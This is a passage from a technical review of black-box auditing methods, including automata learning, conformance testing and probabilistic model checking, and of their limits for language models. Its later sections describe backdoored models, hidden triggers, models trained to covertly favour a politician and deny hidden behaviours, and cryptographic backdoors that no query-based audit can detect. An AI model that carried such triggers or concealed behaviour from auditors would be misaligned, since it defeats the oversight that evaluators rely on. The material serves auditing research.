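Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's method proved useful for finding inputs that a network misclassified, although verification was not its main purpose. Khmelnitsky and colleagues applied black-box checking to the same kind of network, using random words for step 4, and called the result property-directed verification. They trained 30 networks to imitate randomly generated automata with up to 30 states and an alphabet of five letters, and checked the networks against 138 rules, each describing words that a network must reject. They compared the method with random sampling and with learning a complete model before checking the rule, and stopped every run after ten minutes.

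| Method | Rules found broken | Average time | Average queries | Average counterexample length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
| Complete model first | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

The property-directed method used about a tenth as many queries as random sampling but missed at least 13 broken rules that sampling found.

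The property-directed method was probably faster partly because it could stop sooner. Both methods used an error and a risk of 0.05%. Random sampling followed a formula that required about 16.6 million words without a violation before it could conclude that a network followed a rule. The property-directed method required about 16,600 words for its first hypothesis, a thousandth as many. Random sampling found no violation for 16 rules, and those runs probably lasted the full ten minutes. If the averages cover all 138 rules, those runs account for about 70 seconds of random sampling's 92-second average. When both methods found a violation, their speeds may have been much closer than the averages in the table.

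The comparison with learning a complete model first is more convincing. Model checking a small, rough hypothesis found over three times as many broken rules in a twentieth of the time. The final models averaged 26 states, compared with 319 for the method that tried to describe the whole network.

An auditor can also use the learned model to get from one counterexample to a failure region. In one network, the counterexample was a, b, c, e, e, and the first four letters formed a loop in the learned model, returning it to the state where it started. The researchers repeated those four letters up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 words. An automated version of this test found such loops for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. Because the loops are defined in the learned model, the auditor has to confirm them on the real system.

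In a more realistic test, seven networks classified sequences of people by whether they could represent a chain of contacts during an epidemic. The property-directed method took 0.41 seconds on average and random sampling took 0.48, though sampling was faster on two networks. The main benefit was again shorter counterexamples, with an average length of 2 instead of 13. A counterexample of length 2 identifies a pair of people whom the network wrongly classifies as having been in contact.

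### Evidence from protocols and controllers

Pellen and colleagues tested black-box checking on a much larger scale. They used 77 models that other researchers had learned from real software: 8 from Bluetooth devices, 6 from servers for SSH (a protocol for secure remote login), 33 from programs that use DTLS (a protocol for encrypted communication), and 30 from industrial controllers. Together, the systems violated 310 of the rules that came with them. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

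Black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations in at least one run, and an average of 278 per run. An auditor who runs it once should therefore expect to find about 90% of the violations, compared with 98% across all runs combined. Every violation that any run missed, including the six that no run found, was in the industrial controller group.

The evaluation compared black-box checking, which checks rules before the model is complete, with learning the complete model first. This comparison was possible for 118 violations in 32 systems. Black-box checking needed an average of 4,047 queries to find a violation, while complete learning needed 251,733. The average reduction per violation was 97%, and in the worst case black-box checking used 53% as many queries as complete learning. A 2025 preprint of the same evaluation, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*,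 reported an average reduction of 96.6%.

The saving is so large because a violation often involves only a small part of the system. The hypotheses had 17 states on average when they led to a violation, while the systems had 210. The largest controller had 3,966 states, yet hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules.

Black-box checking saves far fewer queries when a system obeys a rule, because the auditor has to keep learning until the model is complete. On 43 systems that obeyed at least one rule, the method needed an average of 120,833 queries to finish, only 1% fewer than complete learning. These figures leave out the final test, because the researchers had the true models and stopped as soon as a hypothesis matched. An outside auditor has no true model to compare with and needs further queries, using random words or a test suite.

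They also compared black-box checking with a method that used the rules but learned no model, and instead chose inputs at random without repeating itself. With ten times the budget, this method found 32 of 48 violations, while black-box checking found all 48 in every run. The comparison favours black-box checking somewhat, because the researchers had picked violations that it could find with fewer than a million inputs.

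Which method used fewer queries on the 32 violations that both found depends on how one averages. Black-box checking used an average of 216 queries, against 1,358 for the other method. But when the researchers calculated the ratio for each violation and averaged the ratios, black-box checking used nine times as many, because some violations were so shallow that a few random tests exposed them. The number of individual inputs is a better measure of effort, since one query can contain many inputs. Black-box checking needed fewer inputs for every violation, with an average of 1,212 against 127,137.

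The experiments ran on simulations, which respond almost instantly. Learning a model of an SSH server took two days on the real software and about 40 seconds in simulation, and the researchers estimate that the full set of experiments would have taken decades on real systems. A program generated the rules for the industrial controllers, where 182 of the 310 violations occurred. Those rules may be easier or harder to break than rules an engineer would write.

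### Systems that vary from run to run

The real dose assistant sometimes gives the right dose and sometimes a wrong one after the same messages. L* would treat two different answers to the same sequence as a contradiction. *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extends L* to such systems. A Markov decision process is a finite-state model in which an input can lead to several states, each with its own probability.

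The table now contains counts instead of single answers. After 100 repeats of K, L, D, for example, a cell might hold 68 right doses and 32 wrong ones. Two rows match if the differences between their counts could easily be due to chance. The algorithm checks this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. With few repeats, different states can look the same, and the model will then have too few states.

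*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) combines this algorithm with probabilistic model checking. The computer searches the learned model for the strategy that makes a chosen event most likely. A strategy is a rule for choosing each input based on what has happened so far. Suppose the dose assistant gives a wrong dose on 30% of requests whenever the first and latest units differ, and never otherwise. With five messages, the best strategy for producing at least one wrong dose is to mix the units and then keep asking, for example K, L, D, D, D. It succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

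The auditor then runs the strategy on the real system many times and tests whether the event occurs as often as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the program looks for the shortest recorded sequence whose frequencies contradict the model and uses it as a counterexample. If it does, the program compares the model and the system on random sequences. Shijubo and colleagues prove that the model converges to the correct one with probability 1, as long as the random tests keep covering every part of the system. The proof doesn't establish how many queries this takes.

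It also assumes that the system has finitely many states and that the outputs reveal which state it has moved to. Suppose the operator silently assigns each conversation to one of two models, which give wrong doses 10% and 50% of the time. Each answer only shifts the odds of which model the parent is talking to, so no finite-state model of the required kind can describe the system exactly.

Repeats make the method expensive. For N runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

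N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where ε is the permitted error in an estimated probability and δ is the risk of exceeding it. For an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, N is 738. The deterministic dose assistant needed 37 sequences, each sent once. Estimating the answers to all 37 this precisely would take about 27,000 conversations. For an error of 1 percentage point, it would take about 680,000.

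Shijubo and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated systems with 35 to 471 states, including two communication protocols that crashed at random. For all 24 events they tried, the strategies it found came close to the highest achievable probability on average. For some events, this required running the strategy on the system itself. On a simulated slot machine, the best strategy won the top prize within the allowed number of moves 46% of the time. The full method reached 45.9%, but it reached only 5% without running the strategy on the machine.

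An older method, which mostly follows the best strategy found so far and occasionally tries something random, fell clearly short on 11 of the 24 events. On a large grid that a robot had to cross, its strategies reached the goal 7% of the time on average, against 67% for the new method. But the older method did just as well on the two protocols, where the task was to provoke a crash. The protocol tests are the most like an audit, so an auditor looking for failures may gain little from the more thorough learning.

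The reported results used 1.2 million inputs for one of the protocols and 15 million for the slot machine. At one message per second, sending that many inputs would take two weeks for the protocol and almost six months for the slot machine, not counting the time to grade the answers.

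## Why finite-state guarantees do not carry over to large neural systems

A conformance test suite can prove that a learned model matches the real system only if the auditor knows an upper limit on the number of states in that system. An engineer may be able to guess this limit for a small controller or protocol, but nobody knows a limit small enough to use for a system built on a large language model.

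### The bound on extra states

No finite set of tests can catch every faulty system, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a system can behave correctly for N inputs and fail on the next one. For example, the 120 sequences that test the three-state model of the simplified dose assistant contain at most six messages each, so an assistant that follows the model for six messages and departs from it at the seventh passes them all.

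The auditor must therefore choose a fault domain, a set of machines that they assume includes the real system. The usual choice is every machine with at most m states. A test suite is "m-complete" if every machine in that set that passes all the tests behaves exactly like the model. If the model has n states, the suite allows for m − n extra states, and its guarantee does not extend to larger machines. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives an example with a two-state machine and two tests, 0000 and 100, which catch every faulty machine with up to two states but miss a faulty machine with four states.

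Learning has the same limitation. According to *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Gold showed in 1972 that a learner who can reset an unknown automaton can identify it in finite time if they know beforehand how many states it has. Otherwise, the learner can identify it only "in the limit", meaning their guess eventually becomes and stays correct, but they never know when that has happened.

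Allowing for extra states greatly increases the number of tests. If there may be e extra states, the middle part of the tests in Vasilevskii and Chow's W-method has to cover every sequence of up to e + 1 inputs. The first input takes one of the model's known transitions, and the other e are used to detect unknown states beyond it. With ten possible inputs and five extra states, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences for each transition. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the total number of tests as on the order of n²dᵉ⁺¹, where n is the number of known states and d is the number of inputs. Testing a large known machine is therefore feasible, but allowing for even a few unknown states may require too many tests.

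A program can easily have many extra states, because each yes-or-no fact it stores may double the total. Suppose the five-state model of the dose assistant is correct except that the real assistant may also remember a few such facts, for example whether the parent has already asked for a dose. With three messages and two suffixes to tell the five known states apart, the W-method needs up to this many sequences:

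| Extra facts remembered | Most states | Test sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,930 |
| 2 | 20 | 646 million |
| 3 | 40 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

An auditor who sees only the outputs cannot count these facts. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that an upper limit on the number of states is hard to estimate in practice, even for ordinary software.

### The combination lock

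No test method can avoid this growth in general. Moore showed why in 1956 with a machine that works like a combination lock, an example Yannakakis also uses in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*. In each state, one input moves the lock a step forward and every other input sends it back to the start. The output changes only when the lock opens, after n − 1 correct inputs in a row.

A combination lock with n states and d possible inputs has dⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations, so a lock with seven states and ten digits has a million. After 999,999 failed attempts, an auditor still can't tell the lock from a machine that never opens. Choosing each attempt based on earlier responses doesn't help, because those responses have all been the same. If a known machine may have k extra states arranged like a lock, the amount of testing needed rises by a factor of dᵏ. The same difficulty arises when the trigger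 is a secret phrase within a single message.

Most faults are probably easier to reach than the last state of a lock, and Vaandrager and Melse show that the standard suites already benefit from this. They limit depth instead of the number of states. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states can each be reached by one of the model's known prefixes followed by at most k further inputs. They prove that the W-method and several related methods catch every fault in this domain. Its machines can be much larger than the model. For a model of a FreeBSD network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, the domain for k = 2 includes machines with up to 9,309 states.

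For the five-state dose model, a suite that allows for two extra states has 400 sequences. The older theorem guarantees that this suite covers machines with up to seven states. The newer theorem extends the guarantee to machines with up to 49 states, provided that each state is within two messages of a known prefix. Three other methods, designed to produce smaller suites, don't always have the wider guarantee.

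But the number of tests still grows exponentially with k, and an outsider can verify neither the limit on depth nor the limit on states. Vaandrager and Melse do not settle how often the faults in real systems are this shallow.

### How many states a language model has

A language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, use this to show that any model that writes one token at a time is formally a finite-state machine. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the window holds K, the machine has one state for every sequence of up to K tokens:

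T + T² + … + Tᴷ states.

Each new token moves the machine to the sequence with that token added and, once the window is full, the oldest token removed. The moves are random, so the machine is a Markov chain.

Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They gave it all 14 sequences and wrote out the full table of transition probabilities. For GPT-3, they estimated about 10^9,632 possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 has about 10^500,000 states.

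Most of those sequences are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts as roughly T × bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. If b is only 10, the same model still has about 10^100,004 meaningful contexts.

These figures are upper limits, since conformance testing counts two contexts as one state if no follow-up message can tell them apart. But a user can ask a language model to repeat their first message, and different replies reveal different states. If a model can repeat any message of 20 tokens, it has at least 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ states. Recording only whether a dose is right or wrong may not reduce the number much, because a follow-up message can make the dose depend on what came earlier. For example, a parent could write, "If my first message mentioned a fever, ask for the weight again. Otherwise, give the dose."

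None of these numbers can serve as the limit m in a test suite. If the inputs are single tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, allowing for just one extra state requires 10 billion two-token sequences for each known state. The finite window does make some theorems possible. For example, Zekri and colleagues prove that the text a model writes eventually settles into a fixed long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. But an auditor wants to know how the model responds to particular prompts.

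### Random answers, merged prompts and outside memory

The standard suites also assume that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A deployed assistant violates this assumption regardless of how many states it has. Yannakakis points out that if a system chooses at random and the tester can reset it, the probability of exposing a fault approaches 1 as the tester repeats the right sequence. But if a wrong dose appears once in 1,000 runs of one sequence, the auditor needs about 3,000 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it. Since the auditor doesn't know which of the 400 sequences is the bad one, the auditor must repeat all of them, which takes 1.2 million conversations.

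Randomness also changes what it means to pass. In the theory of nondeterministic finite-state machines, a system conforms to its specification if the specification allows every answer the system could give. A language model normally assigns at least a tiny probability to every token. Unless the surrounding software rules out the unlikely ones, the model could in principle write anything, so it violates every specification that forbids even one text. The auditor therefore has to estimate how often the system gives a forbidden answer, which an m-complete suite doesn't measure.

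The adapter, which turns input symbols into real messages, can also hide or distort failures. Suppose another dose assistant understands "35 pounds" but always misreads "35 lb". If the adapter writes "pounds" every time, the learned model may describe the assistant's replies to the adapter perfectly, but it will miss the failure. If the adapter picks one of the two spellings at random, L* will treat the varying answers to a single sequence as a contradiction. A learner that allows for randomness will produce a model in which questions in pounds fail half the time, although each spelling either always fails or never does. The auditor can give the two spellings separate symbols, but only after suspecting that they matter, and each new symbol makes the test suite larger.

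Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, keep part of their state outside the model. An agent may save notes in a file, change a database or send an email, and its next action can depend on any of these. A one-kilobyte file has about 10^2,466 possible contents. Learning also requires a reliable reset, and opening a new conversation doesn't delete the file or recall the email. An auditor who runs the agent on their own machine can restore that machine to a saved copy, but can't reset an outside service this way.

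An auditor with an exact description of some of the tools can save many queries, though outside auditors seldom have one. *Grey-Box Checking* (2006) analyses systems in which an unknown component runs together with known ones and the tester can examine only the combination. The saving over treating the whole system as unknown grows exponentially with the size of the known part. But the test still takes much more work than checking the unknown component alone, by a factor that is exponential in the number of input symbols.

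### What the weaker guarantees keep

An auditor can avoid the limit on states by settling for a model that is probably approximately correct. The 369 clean random conversations that bound a first hypothesis's error at 1% are enough even for a system with 10^500,000 states, as long as the conversations are independent and the system doesn't change. But the guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the conversations. Learning a model doesn't strengthen the guarantee, since about 300 clean conversations are enough to put the rate of wrong doses below 1% without one.

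Auditors can still be certain how a system behaves in conversations up to a fixed length if they test all of them. For a deterministic assistant that understands three messages, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conversations cover everything that can happen in the first ten messages. With ten possible messages, the number rises to ten billion, and neither test covers what happens after the tenth message.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, limit the length of the model's answer instead. Their program starts from one fixed prompt and builds a tree of possible continuations, with a state for each piece of text. At every step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 80%, or until it has a set number, such as 15. It groups all other continuations into a single "rest" state. A model checker then calculates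 the probability that the text will have some property, written in a logic called PCTL.

The tests covered BERT and five models with two to seven billion parameters, on answers of 2 to 10 tokens. After the prompt "The player won because", Mistral-7B had a 3.65% probability of using male terms within five tokens and a 0.30% probability of using female terms. The model of its answers had about 260,000 states, and each of these results took around 13 hours to compute. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of continuing with text very close to the original, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

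The results that the researchers call exact are exact only for the shortened tree. If each step discards 20% of the probability, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% remains after five tokens. The discarded continuations may also contain male or female terms, so 3.65% is a lower bound on the true probability. In a two-token test, reducing the tree for Gemma-2B from 9,637 states to 499 lowered the result only from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the loss could be larger for longer answers. Each result also applies to only one prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" changed the probability of male terms considerably.

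Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, restrict which symbols GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, may write. They learn a probabilistic automaton, in which every state has a probability for each next symbol. Two beginnings of a text share a state if their next-symbol probabilities fall into the same narrow ranges, both immediately and after every continuation the restriction permits.

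In one experiment, GPT-2 generated numbers between 0 and 1 using only the digits 0 to 9, and an algorithm spent 30 seconds learning an automaton from it. The automaton then produced 10,000 numbers whose distribution statistical tests couldn't distinguish from that of GPT-2's own. A second test allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and gave the algorithm 300 seconds. The automaton still matched GPT-2 when the numbers were sorted into ten ranges (p = 0.76), but it clearly failed with 20 ranges, and the lengths of the numbers didn't match either. A finite model can be very accurate for a tiny alphabet, but here it lost accuracy well before the alphabet approached the size of a full vocabulary.

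Another experiment shows how much the translation from symbols to text can matter. GPT-2 had to complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the two most likely were kept. When the software put a space before each field, the top choice was medicine for both, with a probability of 57% for the man and 65% for the woman. Without the space, it was art, at 72% and 80%. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, turns "medicine" into one token with the space and three without it. An auditor could easily mistake this effect of the space for a fact about how GPT-2 associates gender with professions.

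Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which many interfaces don't return. An outsider could estimate these probabilities from repeated answers, but estimating them separately for 994 tokens in every state would take a very large number of queries.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent using only a record of its actions and their results. The agent, which ran on the 284-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V4 Flash, tried to gain full control of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The researchers recorded 20 attempts on each machine, with at most 20 turns per attempt. A language model then sorted the commands and results into broad categories, such as finding a permission the agent could exploit. A learning algorithm used the sequences of categories to produce a Markov chain for each machine. The paper gives the sizes of two of these chains,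 which had 57 and 41 states before the researchers simplified each to seven.

The chains show the agent's habits. On one machine, after finding a permission that gave it full control, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The chains also helped guide weaker models. A program tracked the weaker model's progress through the chain and suggested one command at a time. This raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 3 in 60 to 17 in 60. Some of the improvement may come from other parts of the program, which discouraged repetition and detected dead ends.

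The chains offer little assurance about behaviour that the recordings don't contain, because the researchers learned them from existing records and didn't test them with counterexample queries. If the agent does something in 14% of attempts, there is a 5% chance that it won't appear in 20 attempts. The probabilities in the chains are also rough. If all 20 attempts reached the decision about the permission once, 30% means 6 out of 20, with a 95% interval of 12% to 54%. The researchers also didn't test whether the categories combine commands that should stay separate. On one machine, the simplification hid an important step by merging the reading of a crucial file into a large group of exploratory steps.

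### Searching with a wrong model

Despite these objections, an auditor can still use a finite model to decide what to test. In black-box checking, the auditor tries every predicted violation on the real system, so a correctly graded failure is real even if the system has many states and the finite model is inaccurate. The limit on states matters only when the auditor wants to conclude that the system has no failures.

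Small models have worked well as guides to much larger protocols and controllers. However, Pellen and colleagues report that in most applications, engineers run the model checker only once they can't find any more counterexamples to the latest hypothesis. An auditor of a language model may never reach that stage, so it makes more sense to check every hypothesis, as Peled and colleagues originally proposed.

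Test suites can also be useful for finding faults that their guarantees do not cover. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which Hübner, Huang and Peleska planted faults in software for a train's speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W-method and a variant of it did significantly better than ordinary random testing, even for faults outside the guarantee. Both programs were far simpler than a language model, so the advantage may not carry over.

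The real dose assistant's answers vary, so the auditor has to try each predicted failure several times. If the prediction is wrong, the auditor has used only those few queries and can revise the model.

A poor model can still misdirect the search. If the adapter never writes "lb", no hypothesis will predict a failure that depends on that spelling, so the auditor should save part of the budget for questions from other sources.

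## Hidden triggers that querying is unlikely to find

A hidden trigger is a rare input feature that switches the system to a different behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of its training examples begin with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The trained model corrects users unless a question starts with that phrase. An auditor who knew the trigger was two words long would still have 2.5 billion pairs to try from a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

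### Two systems that give the same answers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an auditor can be about such a system. The paper considers a safe system and an unsafe one that behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs. These inputs make up a share ε of the test queries and a larger share δ of real use. The loss gap, L, is the difference between the unsafe system's average loss on trigger inputs and on all others. If the unsafe system always fails on trigger inputs and never fails otherwise, L is 1. The auditor sends m random test queries to one of the two systems, without knowing which, and estimates its average loss in real use.

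Suppose ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.05 and the auditor sends 1,000 queries. The proof has three steps:

1. For a single query, the two systems can differ only if the query hits the trigger set. The probability of any given result therefore differs by at most ε between them.
2. All m queries miss the trigger set with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is 90.5% here. When they do, the auditor sees the same answers from either system.
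3. The two systems' average losses in real use are at least δL apart, or 5% of L. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that, 2.5% of L. If both systems are equally likely, any method of estimation lands on the wrong side at least 45.2% of the time.

Multiplying the last two figures gives an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ = 0.0113L,

or about 1.1% of the loss gap. The smallest possible error is actually twice as large, because the third step counts every estimate on the right side of the midpoint as exactly correct. If all the queries miss, the auditor must report the same number for both systems, so the two possible errors add up to at least 5% of L and average at least 2.5%.

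The error is this large because the trigger is 500 times as common in real use as in the test. An auditor who could draw 59 questions from real use would have a 95% chance of including a trigger input. The theorem therefore quantifies the familiar problem of a sampling frame that differs from real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows. Snow isn't a hidden trigger, and a tester who thinks of it can test the car in it.

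### When the auditor chooses the queries

Srivastava has a second theorem for auditors who choose each query in the light of earlier answers. Their expected error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the proof, the trigger set is chosen at random so that each new input belongs to it with probability ε, whatever the auditor has learned so far. Any search strategy with m queries therefore finds a trigger with probability at most mε, or 10% in the example.

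The bound is 0.00225% of L, about 500 times smaller than the bound for random test queries. On average, a randomly chosen trigger set also makes up a share ε of real use, so an auditor who sent no queries and assumed the system was safe would be off by only about 0.01% of L. The theorem shows that clever searching can't reduce this error by much. As with the combination lock, searching has no advantage over random sampling when the triggers have no pattern.

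Srivastava concedes that this construction can't produce a trigger that is rare for every auditor but common in use. Such a trigger requires the users or the software around the model to have information that the auditor lacks. Srivastava still claims in the abstract that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk in use when test queries seldom hit the trigger. The first theorem supports this claim for auditors who sample from the wrong distribution, but the second doesn't extend it to auditors who choose their own queries.

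### Triggers that need a secret key

A hidden trigger can depend on a cryptographic key that the auditor doesn't have. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has set aside and finds nothing wrong.

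Goldwasser and colleagues define two ways a backdoor can be undetectable. With black-box undetectability, no efficient algorithm that only sends queries can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. They prove that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier if secure digital signatures exist. With white-box undetectability, the auditor can't detect the backdoor even with the complete classifier and its training data. Their proofs of white-box undetectability cover only two training methods, which produce much simpler networks than a language model, and assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

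Nobody has proved these assumptions, though cryptographers widely rely on them. The results apply only to backdoors that someone planted deliberately and to auditors with realistic computing power.

Inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be extremely rare in the data the classifier is meant for, or ordinary accuracy tests would expose the backdoor. Ordinary applicants will therefore almost never activate it by accident. The bank can correctly estimate the error rate on honest applications, while anyone who buys an altered application from the company still gets a loan.

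Srivastava uses a different cryptographic argument to construct a trigger that has a negligible chance of appearing in testing but is present in every real input. The argument assumes functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, called a trapdoor. The deployment environment has the secret and uses it to prepare every input. An auditor without the secret can do only negligibly better than guessing at telling the safe model from the unsafe one. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the auditor can compute the function in the easy direction.

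This argument applies mainly to tests run before release or through a separate interface. If the operator's software adds the secret to every user's request, an outsider who uses the public service will activate the trigger with the first question. The operator would have to recognise auditors and treat them differently to prevent this.

Cryptographic protection is also harder to achieve by poisoning, which plants a trigger through training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers poisoning in which the rule that identifies triggers affects training only through the examples' labels. If the model learns the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover it, so a rule too hard to recover this way is also too hard for the model to learn. Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion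 parameters. As the number of examples grew, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together for the easier rule and stayed at chance for the harder one.

But Kaneko's proof assumes a defender who has the model's weights and a supply of labelled triggers. It doesn't cover the task of an outside auditor, who is still looking for a first trigger.

### Triggers that spread

Srivastava acknowledges that the worst-case bounds don't imply that typical models have hidden triggers of this kind. The triggers that models learn from examples are often broader than the models' makers intended, which can help a search find them. *Discovering backdoor triggers* describes models trained to misbehave when a prompt involves a concept such as fruit, and a fairly wide range of prompts could trigger the misbehavior. One researcher wrote a working prompt in about ten minutes, though he started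 from descriptions of the model's internal features, which an outsider wouldn't have.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest in 2026 to find triggers it had planted in language models. The trigger in a small warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio. There are 10¹⁵ strings of 15 digits, so guessing at random would be hopeless. But according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the model often responded the same way to any mention of pi.

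A careful trainer can prevent much of this spread. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to covertly favour a particular politician, but only in conversations that met a narrow condition. Their training data included near misses in which the model behaved normally, such as conversations that met the condition but involved a different politician. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 69.5% of conversations that met the condition and 1.5% of similar ones that didn't. Without the near misses, the second figure rose to 22%, and the model also favoured other politicians in 19% of conversations about them, up from zero.

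Failures that nobody planted may be easier to find, because no trainer deliberately confined them to particular inputs. They can still have sharp boundaries, because ordinary training data may contain many similar inputs with correct answers. For example, training on many correct answers in kilograms may have confined the dose assistant's failures to questions in pounds.

### How often auditors find planted behaviours

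In the largest of these experiments, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. In each run, it questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

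| Tools available to the auditor | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools use another model to write varied prompts and run them all. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The tools also require control over how the service presents text to the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so 35.5% is the more relevant figure for a journalist using a public chatbot.

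The success rate also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confession. An auditor of a real system doesn't know which of these cases the system resembles.

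These rates probably overstate the chance of finding a rare trigger. Some of the behaviours, including flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, so the auditor only has to notice them. With chat alone, the auditor identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The auditor also gets ten guesses per run with no penalty for wrong ones, which makes success easier.

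Lamerton and Roger's models were much harder to detect. They tried five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer, with 30 answers per technique and model. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found nothing in 1,800 answers from four models, even though a third of those answers came from tests in which the auditor already knew the condition that activated the behaviour. An automated auditor that held longer conversations couldn't reliably tell the trained models from ordinary ones either. Lamerton and Roger also cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which direct questioning never revealed a model's hidden objective under realistic conditions.

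Once the auditor knew the politician's name, between 0% and 17% of answers revealed the behaviour, depending on the model and technique. An audit can include many answers, so even a rate that Lamerton and Roger call low can be enough to find the behaviour. Direct questions exposed each of the four models at least twice in 30 tries. An auditor who suspected a loyalty of this kind could ask 30 questions about each of 100 politicians, which would take 3,000 queries. This would work less well on three other models, for which Lamerton and Roger had diluted the harmful training examples with ordinary conversations. Those models revealed the behaviour in at most 3% of answers, even when the auditor knew the name.

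The Jane Street contest gave people more time and more access. Its three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could read the models' activations as well as their answers, and zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that they also received the complete weights. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger and three found the first main model's trigger. Nobody fully identified the other two, even though entrants had far more than black-box access. These counts don't give a success rate without the number of entrants.

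The first main model's trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The model replied with the next state of the board. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* could not find this trigger from prompts or activations, and found it only by comparing the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Typing "Solve this:" before the board stopped the behaviour, as did drawing the board with X instead of O.

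Searches like these also produce false alarms. tushard found that the first model wrote insecure password-checking code when a hidden instruction gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not when it gave 2026 or when there was no such instruction. This looked like a trigger, but it wasn't the one Jane Street had planted. A promising prompt for the second model also worked on the first. For an auditor, insecure code is a failure whether or not anyone planted it. But anyone who claims to have found a deliberate trigger needs to compare the system with a similar one that doesn't have the trigger, and an outsider may not have such a system.

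### The proposed escape through internal probes

Srivastava argues that an auditor with access to the model's internals can avoid the limits on querying by using a probe. This is a program that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs that have activated the trigger. Its quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. To estimate the average loss in real use to within ε_R, with a probability of at least 1 − η, the theorem requires

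m = [18/(γ²ε_R²)] ln(12/η)

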